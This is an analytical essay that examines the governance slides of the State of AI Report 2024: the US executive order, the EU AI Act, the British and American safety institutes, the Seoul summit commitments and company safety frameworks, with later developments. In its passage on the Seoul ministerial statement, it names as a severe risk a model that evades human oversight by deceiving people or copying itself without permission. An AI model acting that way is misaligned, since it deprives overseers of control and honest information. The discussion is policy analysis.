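# The State of AI Report 2024 on AI governance: the EU AI Act, the US executive order, safety institutes and chip controls

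## The October 2024 report and what it said about governance

The State of AI Report is a yearly slide deck on progress in artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, has published it since 2018, at first with Ian Hogarth, another technology investor. It is free to read, and its Creative Commons licence allows reuse with credit. The seventh edition came out on 10 October 2024 and runs to more than 200 slides.

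Most of those slides concern research results, companies and chips. A few dozen deal with governance, meaning the laws, public bodies and agreements that states use to try to steer AI. In the twelve months they cover, the EU passed its AI Act, the US president regulated the most capable models by executive order, several governments founded institutes to test such models, and the US government tightened its limits on chip sales to China.

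### Authors, reviewers and interests

The State of AI Report's *About The State of AI* page describes the report as independent and distinguishes it from vendor-sponsored reports. A report can be independent in that sense even if the people who write it have a large stake in the industry. According to the opening slides of *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024), Benaich has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research and invests in "AI-first" companies, while Alex Chalmers, Air Street's platform lead, previously advised big technology companies, start-ups and investors on policy at the consultancy Milltown Partners. The edition's web page, *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), lists Benaich and his firm as the author, but the deck closes with both men's names.

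Their declaration of interests is general and takes up one slide near the end. They state that they invest in or advise a number of the companies whose work they cite, and they point to Air Street's online portfolio. None of the governance slides has its own disclosure. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) named Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent among his investments. Black Forest Labs and Profluent both feature in the Research part of the 2024 deck, but the 2024 declaration does not show whether Air Street already held them.

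The financial interest is less direct in the governance slides. Regulation of AI start-ups costs their investors money, and Benaich and Chalmers list venture capitalists among those who pushed back against California's AI safety bill. That is a reason to be careful with how they characterize regulation, though their dates and thresholds are easy to check against the legal texts.

The State of AI Report 2024 credits twelve people with critical review. The list doesn't give their affiliations or show who read the policy slides. At least one reviewer, Corina Gurau, was close to the project, having helped produce the previous edition while on Air Street's staff.

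Hogarth's absence from the 2024 edition is relevant to its content. In June 2023 the UK Government announced, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that he would chair a new body with £100 million of initial funding and direct access to the prime minister. That October Benaich (2023), in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023*, said his co-author had stepped back from writing. The body, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth remained chair through both changes.

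The 2024 deck assesses an institute that grew out of the work of Ian Hogarth, Benaich's co-author on the first five editions. Benaich and Chalmers do not mention this tie on their slide about the institute or in their declaration of interests. The slide records a debate about whether the institute should be running tests that depend on companies' goodwill, so it is not an advertisement. Still, the UK Government handled the same kind of problem more thoroughly, by naming the companies and the remedy for each. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at a price fixed as of June 2023, and arranged to make no personal gain from his holding in Stability AI.

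Some press coverage missed Hogarth's departure. *A Year of Contending Forces*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, credited the 2024 edition to "investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth". Had Hogarth co-written it, he would have been reviewing the institute he chaired.

### Where the governance slides are

The first edition, in 2018, had a part on politics but none on safety. The 2024 edition has five parts (Research, Industry, Politics, Safety and Predictions), and governance appears in the first four.

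| Part | Slides | Governance matter |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 37–38 | Chinese models and their standing despite US chip rules |
| Industry | 102–104 | Chips redesigned for China, rented computing, smuggling |
| Politics | 153–173 | US, EU, UK and Chinese regulation; export and investment controls |
| Safety | 177–180 | Summits, safety institutes, infrastructure, US party politics |

The report covers the safety institutes and chip smuggling outside its Politics section. The core of that section is seven slides, 154 to 160, on regulation in the US, Europe, Britain and China, followed by three on semiconductors. (Each slide number is one lower than its PDF page number.) The other Politics slides cover energy supply and climate pledges, defence companies and drones, publicly funded computing, sovereign wealth funds, Japan's start-up market, jobs and growth, election misinformation, and whether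 the US might nationalise its AI laboratories.

A typical slide makes one claim in its heading, backs it with a sentence or two of summary, and adds a few bullets and perhaps a picture. Headings often run on from one slide to the next, so that a slide on the federal executive order leads into "…while states pursue their own, more controversial, rules". The format is quick to read and easy to quote, but it leaves little room for qualification, and a statute of more than a hundred articles gets the same space as a single company's new chip. The State of AI Report describes itself as a compilation of the most interesting things its authors had seen, and it was not meant to be systematic.

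### The main theses

On the summary slide, Benaich and Chalmers write that global governance efforts had stalled while national and regional rules continued to advance. The global efforts were the summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, which produced unenforceable promises. Benaich (2024) was sharper in his launch post, *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024*, writing that the boom in summits and pacts had "failed to paper over significant disagreements about governance". He also saw buyers' remorse in Europe over the AI Act.

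On national rules, the report's summary claims slightly more than its slides support. It describes controversial legislation as "passing in the US and EU", but the US federal measure was an executive order, not legislation, and California's SB 1047, the state bill the report singles out as most controversial, was vetoed. Colorado did pass a law on high-risk AI systems, so the statement is not false, but it makes the American record look more like the European one than it was.

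The report also argues that companies that had warned of human extinction in 2023 were busy selling to businesses and consumers by 2024. One slide captions 2023 "AI is dangerous" and 2024 "Plz use my app". The main example is OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned after a staff revolt and pressure from Microsoft, and a new board took over. Jan Leike, who worked on controlling future AI systems, later left for Anthropic, and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left to start his own company.

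This is good evidence of who won at OpenAI, though Benaich and Chalmers concede that the full circumstances remain unknown. It is weaker evidence about the industry, where mostly the public talk had changed. Their slides show Anthropic supporting the amended California bill while OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and much of the Safety part covers new research by the same companies on attacks, defences and the inner workings of models.

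The State of AI Report 2024 says that the US, Japan and Canada had followed Britain in setting up safety institutes, though on a smaller scale, and treats this growth in government expertise as one of the year's significant developments. Benaich later pointed out that an institute can hire researchers and build tests but still have no guaranteed access to the models it wants to examine, a limit the summary slide only implies.

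The last governance thesis is in the Research part because it is a claim about performance. The State of AI Report 2024 says US sanctions had failed to stop Chinese models from climbing community leaderboards. In the launch post, Benaich used the milder phrase "limited effects" and listed the ways around the rules: stockpiled chips, approved chips, smuggled chips and rented access to chips abroad. The milder phrase fits the evidence better. The leaderboard in question ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the report notes elsewhere a concern that such votes reward a pleasing style. It also places the strongest Chinese models level with the second tier of American ones. Sanctions can slow a laboratory without stopping it, and a ranking of finished models cannot show how much faster the laboratory would have progressed without them.

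The press covered little of this. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, a column for Fortune, called the report "magisterial" and highlighted the narrowing gap between models, the falling cost of using them and the revival of robotics. Kahn mentioned governance once, in the list of forecasts that Benaich had got right.

### Forecasts and grades

Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the following twelve months, which the authors grade themselves in the next edition. The 2024 deck marks the previous year's list with YES, NO or a tilde, which the website now shows as hit, miss and partial. The State of AI Report page on forecasting accuracy defines a partial as a forecast that pointed in the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an investment. The authors advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

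The current scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half. For the ten forecasts in the 2024 deck, Air Street Press (2025) announced a score of 5 out of 10. The other five were two partials and three misses.

The suspicion about partials is fair. The State of AI Report 2023 forecast that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse in the US election. A year later, this was graded a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". In the same list, a forecast that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training one model was graded a miss, with nearly the same comment, "Not quite yet". According to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 deck also broadened one forecast, from a large AI company acquiring a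 chip firm to one that "acquires or builds" it, before counting it as a hit. Under the website's rules, nobody edits the wording after publication. To their credit, the publishers provide the evidence for both complaints on their own site.

Two of the graded forecasts directly concern governance. The State of AI Report 2023 predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments", and a year later the authors graded it a hit. This was a safe forecast, close to the kind they have since criticized, in which predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". The 2024 forecast was riskier. It predicted that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected because lawmakers would worry that they had overreached, and it was graded a partial.

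Across the editions from 2018 to 2024, the six policy forecasts scored 67% with half credit and the four geopolitical ones scored 38%. The groups are so small that changing a single verdict would move either figure a lot. The publishers think their misses are more often wrong about timing than direction. Their best example is a 2018 forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded it a miss in 2019, three years before chips became central to US export policy.

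### Terms used in the rules

The deck opens by defining seventeen technical terms, from "AI agent" to "transformer", but this list leaves out the vocabulary of its governance slides.

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. In October 2024 they included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5, but newer systems have since overtaken all of these. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models need a more stable criterion, and they have usually chosen the amount of computation used to train a model.

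**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Lawmakers use the total as a rough measure of a model's power, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Benaich and Chalmers put its training data at 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the 10²⁶ at which the US executive order required companies to report.

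The deck gives that threshold in "FLOPS", an abbreviation that engineers also use for operations per second. The distinction matters because rules on models are based on the total number of operations in a training run, while rules on chips are based on speed. Training compute also excludes the extra computation a model uses while working on an answer, which gives OpenAI's o1, released the month before the deck, part of its ability.

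An **export control** is a rule that bans selling listed goods or technology abroad or requires a licence to do so. Benaich and Chalmers often call the US chip rules "sanctions", though the rules depend mainly on a chip's capabilities and destination.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise, by a company or a state, that no law enforces. The large AI companies made a set of them to the White House in July 2023, and the summits produced more. An **executive order** has more force. It is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, which can use powers Congress has already given them to place duties on companies. A president can issue one without a new law from Congress, and a later president can revoke it "at the stroke of a pen" (Air Street Press, 2024). When the report came out, less than a month before the presidential election, the Republican platform already promised to revoke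 the executive order on AI.

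## The US executive order and the EU AI Act

The regulation slides begin with the two largest measures of the period. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the EU's AI Act became law the following summer. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Act is still in force, though the EU has delayed some of its main requirements.

### The duty to report

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 affected private companies. It required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023).

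Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if their theoretical maximum speed reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

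The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and how well their developers protected them. This was an indirect basis for a safety rule, and Section 4.2 only required companies to answer questions. It gave nobody the power to license a model or stop its release.

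The US executive order required companies to report to the government "on an ongoing basis", whether or not they planned to release anything. Benaich and Chalmers write that laboratories had to notify the government and share their test results before public deployment, but the order has no such deadline. The requirement was stricter than the slide suggests in one respect, because it covered training that had not yet begun.

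The department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed replacing this one-off survey with quarterly reporting. Companies would declare any training run above the threshold, including those planned for the next six months, and then have 30 days to answer questions. The department expected between zero and fifteen companies to qualify and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, the day after the deck came out, but the slide on the order omits the proposal.

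By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The fact sheet lists more than a hundred actions by federal agencies, all completed on schedule. This is the administration's own tally, and many of the actions are guidance documents. Others required agencies to adopt safeguards for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies also hired over 250 AI specialists.

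The slide also mentions additional requirements for companies using AI in biological synthesis. The order's resulting framework was less strict. It encouraged suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, and from 2025 it would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that did so.

### Two claims about the order

In July 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Benaich and Chalmers say it then "decided to make them binding" through the order, which is mostly wrong. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes the commitments as non-binding. Among other things, the companies promised to test their systems internally and externally, protect model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.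 The order didn't turn any of these promises into a general duty. It overlapped with them mainly on sharing safety information, and even there it required companies to disclose the tests they had run but didn't require them to run any.

The administration also kept the voluntary commitments separate from the executive order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* shows that it was already developing an order when it announced the commitments. Apple signed up in July 2024, nine months after the order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) still called the commitments voluntary.

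The slide's other doubtful claim is that 10²⁶ operations was "slightly more than GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The threshold was about 4.8 times the GPT-4 estimate and twice the Gemini Ultra estimate. Both estimates are imprecise, and some earlier ones for Gemini Ultra were higher, so "slightly more" may have looked reasonable for that model in 2024. For GPT-4, it would be right only if Epoch's estimate were too low by a factor of about four.

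The difference determines whether the rule covered any model in use. The Commerce Department wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The first model above it in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, after the order had ended. On public estimates, the duty therefore applied to clusters and plans for future models, but to no model on the market while the order was in force. Had the order remained, it would have come to cover released models too, as Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

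### Revocation and the 2026 Accord

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. The revocation is item (ggg) of a list in Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The Commerce Department never finalized its reporting rule.

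The federal government turned its attention back to frontier models in June 2026, this time without compelling developers to take part. A new Trump order set up a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and the law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, treats its voluntary nature as central. More surprisingly, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, ranks it above Biden's order in breadth and reach. That view has some merit, because the government obtained paperwork under Biden's order and can now get access to the model itself if the developer agrees.

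On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

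The Accord is firmer than the promises of 2023 in one respect, because it now has deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of each board "will aim" to have met to review compliance. The deadlines make a failure easier to see, but the Accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and each company picks its own auditor. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six.

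Binding American rules on frontier models have come from the states instead. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give "the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it drops SB 1047's liability regime. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, objecting to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, 2025) and singling out the Colorado law that the 2024 deck also cites. An executive order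 cannot repeal a state law, so this one works through lawsuits and funding pressure, as the State of AI Report notes on its scorecard.

### How the AI Act passed

The EU took the slower route of legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with rules based on how AI is used. General-purpose models did not fit this approach well, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the companies that make them.

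The final negotiations nearly failed over that addition. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Benaich and Chalmers credit an intensive Franco-German influence campaign with the split of the model rules into tiers. The campaign did take place, but negotiators had been discussing tiers since October, and the three governments wanted to avoid binding model rules altogether. They failed to do so, because the compromise of December 2023 kept legal duties for every general-purpose model, with lighter ones for most.

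Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The slide treats this vote as the law's passage, but the law also needed the approval of the Council, which represents the national governments and adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties set to begin in stages over the next three years.

### Risk categories and the two tiers

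The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of uses, including social scoring, manipulation that causes serious harm, and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Some are safety components of products that already need approval, such as lifts. Others are used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The Act sets lighter disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes, and adds no obligations for most other AI systems.

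General-purpose models have separate rules because their developers cannot know every way customers will use them. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need, though open-source developers are largely exempt from these two duties. Stricter rules apply to models with **systemic risk**, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

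Benaich and Chalmers write that the additional rules apply to models "being deployed in a sensitive environment", which confuses the model tiers with the high-risk category. A model enters the upper tier because of its capabilities, and the law presumes that it qualifies once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A small model that sorts patients in a hospital may be part of a high-risk system and still be in the lower tier. A model trained above the threshold is presumed to be in the upper tier even if people use it only for low-risk tasks such as writing poems.

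The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and covers far more models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were both above it, and by mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably were, almost none of which Biden's order would have covered.

### Facial recognition and delayed products

The slide on the Act reports that a "full-on ban on facial recognition" had been weakened to allow police use. This is true only of Parliament's June 2023 draft and its proposed ban on all live identification of people in public places by their faces or other biometric features. The Commission's original proposal had already allowed exceptions for the police, and no draft would have stopped people from unlocking a phone with their face.

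The final law is close to the Commission's original proposal. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start before getting approval if they request it within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage for a face is classed as a high-risk use and has its own conditions. The final law was a defeat for the campaigners who had won the ban in Parliament, but describing it as "watered down" omits that the stronger version was itself recent.

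The next slide attributes American companies' trouble in Europe to a combination of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law. The dates make it hard to tell how much the Act contributed. Anthropic opened Claude to European users in May 2024, before the Act was in force and more than a year before its duties for general-purpose models began. The slide itself links Apple's delay to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The remaining case is Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In Meta's case, the deck's following slide describes regulators challenging the company over training on users' posts, which is a data protection issue.

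Benaich and Chalmers' examples show that European rules delayed American products, but those rules were older than the AI Act. A law can influence companies before it applies, and a developer might well hold back a product that it would soon have to change. Benaich and Chalmers give no evidence that the Act had this effect.

### Softer implementation and the Digital Omnibus

The State of AI Report 2024 predicted that lawmakers would have second thoughts and soften the Act's early implementation. The State of AI Report scorecard rated this prediction only "partial", citing "Commission phasing obligations, leaning on a voluntary GPAI Code first" (GPAI is general-purpose AI). This is weak evidence of second thoughts, because the Act already included the staged dates and the code when the report made the prediction. The duties for new general-purpose models also began on time, in August 2025.

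Better evidence came only after the grade was given. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Provision | Date in the 2024 text | Date now |
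|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
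| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment both loosened the law and banned nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The main argument for delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act's requirements are broad. For example, systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. But the standards bodies fell behind schedule, and several governments were late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies. Firms would have had to pay to comply with their best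 guess at what the rules meant, and perhaps pay again if the standards later differed. Small companies would find this hardest because they cannot spread the cost over many products.

Critics, including digital rights and consumer groups, answered that employers and public authorities already use these systems on people, who now have to wait another sixteen months for protection. They also argued that delay is unfair to companies that prepared on time and shows the rest that lobbying works. Their best argument is that a later start exempts more systems, some of them for years. Under the Act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

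The missing standards justified some delay, since a rule that companies cannot interpret does little good. But they don't justify the exemption for systems sold in the meantime, which the EU could have narrowed when it moved the dates. The forecast got the direction right but expected the change too soon, and it held for only part of the law because the rules for general-purpose models kept their dates.

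Those rules now apply to every developer that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

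## The AI safety institutes and the Seoul summit

The executive order and the AI Act each applied to one market. The British government wanted countries and companies to agree on a shared approach to frontier models, so it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

### Bletchley Park

The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify the risks of advanced AI together and to develop policies in proportion to those risks. The declaration set no deadlines and created no duties, though the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described it as a landmark.

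A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. Benaich and Chalmers write that nine companies agreed to "deepen" the access they gave the British government. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is vaguer. Ten countries, the EU and the companies "recognised the importance of" working together to test new models for risks to security and society, but nobody promised access to any particular model. The group included Elon Musk's xAI, which the slide omits, but not China.

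The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented the outcome as a deal to test models before their release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to such testing had not yet provided access.

Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. It took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's research and model testing, while the Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the science and technology department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The US announced its own institute the same week.

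### The British and American institutes

Benaich and Chalmers list three functions for the British institute: testing advanced models before release, building state capacity and conducting research, and coordinating with international partners. The first two are close to the official list. The third originally covered exchanging information with companies, academics and the public as well as other governments.

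The slide omits the limits on the UK institute's role. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute is "not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and has no responsibility for release decisions. The US institute had no regulatory powers either. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It relied on voluntary agreements for access to models.

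The British institute was much larger than the American one. Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, and in April 2024 the Commerce Department was still appointing its leadership team. A month later, the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The British institute now has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it also reports priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

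In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise. The following month the British institute released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model (including any tools the model may use) and a method for scoring the answers. Other teams can then repeat the test on a different model, which makes results easier to compare.

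### What the Seoul summit produced

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government documents and a set of company promises.

| Document | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Support for safety institutes and cooperation on governance |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same group | Joint work on safety science and a network of institutes |
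| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | A published safety framework from each company |

The leaders' group was the same one that backed the testing statement at Bletchley. China signed none of the government documents at Seoul, but the Chinese firm Zhipu joined the company commitments.

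In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, the leaders only "recognize the importance of interoperability" between governance frameworks, meaning national rules that work together so that a company need not start again in each country. Benaich and Chalmers overstate this when they report that the leaders agreed "to develop interoperable governance frameworks". The leaders' plans for safety science were more specific. They might share information about models, create tests together and monitor incidents, and they said they aimed to build an international network.

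The ministers made the most demanding of the government promises. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify when a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. Their examples included a model that meaningfully helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The declaration from the French summit contained no such thresholds.

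Slide 177 leaves out the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the only part of the Seoul package with a deadline and a result that outsiders could easily check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, the companies would:

- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
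- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all.

The companies also promised to assign responsibility and resources for carrying this out, and to report publicly on their progress, though they could withhold sensitive commercial information. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them.

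### The safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only signatories with detailed policies of this kind before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, twelve companies had published one, according to the report's 2025 edition.

Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve published frameworks, ten from the original signatories and two from later ones, Magic and Nvidia. Six companies had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and two Chinese companies that joined later, 01.AI and Minimax. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

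A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already identified, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", including on whether to pause development.

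The low scores are partly due to the standard, since aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. A written policy may also understate or overstate what a company does. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most of the twelve companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Anthropic's framework has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In version 3.0, of February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, regardless of what its competitors did. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, so a revision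 can remove much of the original protection without breaking the commitment. Reviewers at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, concluded in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks still had "weak teeth", citing missing numerical thresholds and a lack of truly independent audits.

### Standards or tests

Benaich and Chalmers describe a debate about whether the British institute should focus on setting standards, which they think it is well equipped to do, or on evaluations, for which it relies more on companies' goodwill. Marc Warner, the head of Faculty AI, a British company that had worked for the Taskforce, argued in February 2024 that the institute could not test every model itself and should set standards for others to apply. His company might have gained from a market for such testing, but his point about the institute's capacity still holds.

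The British government's founding paper for the institute gives two reasons for testing. Outsiders cannot verify the results of companies' tests on their own models, and some tests concern national security and require secret knowledge that only a government has. A standard-setter also needs experience of testing, because it is hard to specify a good test for biological weapons risk without first trying several that work poorly.

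By October 2024 the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and Google DeepMind had made some Gemini models available. OpenAI had said it would give the US institute early access to its next model. The slide omits the firmer agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release.

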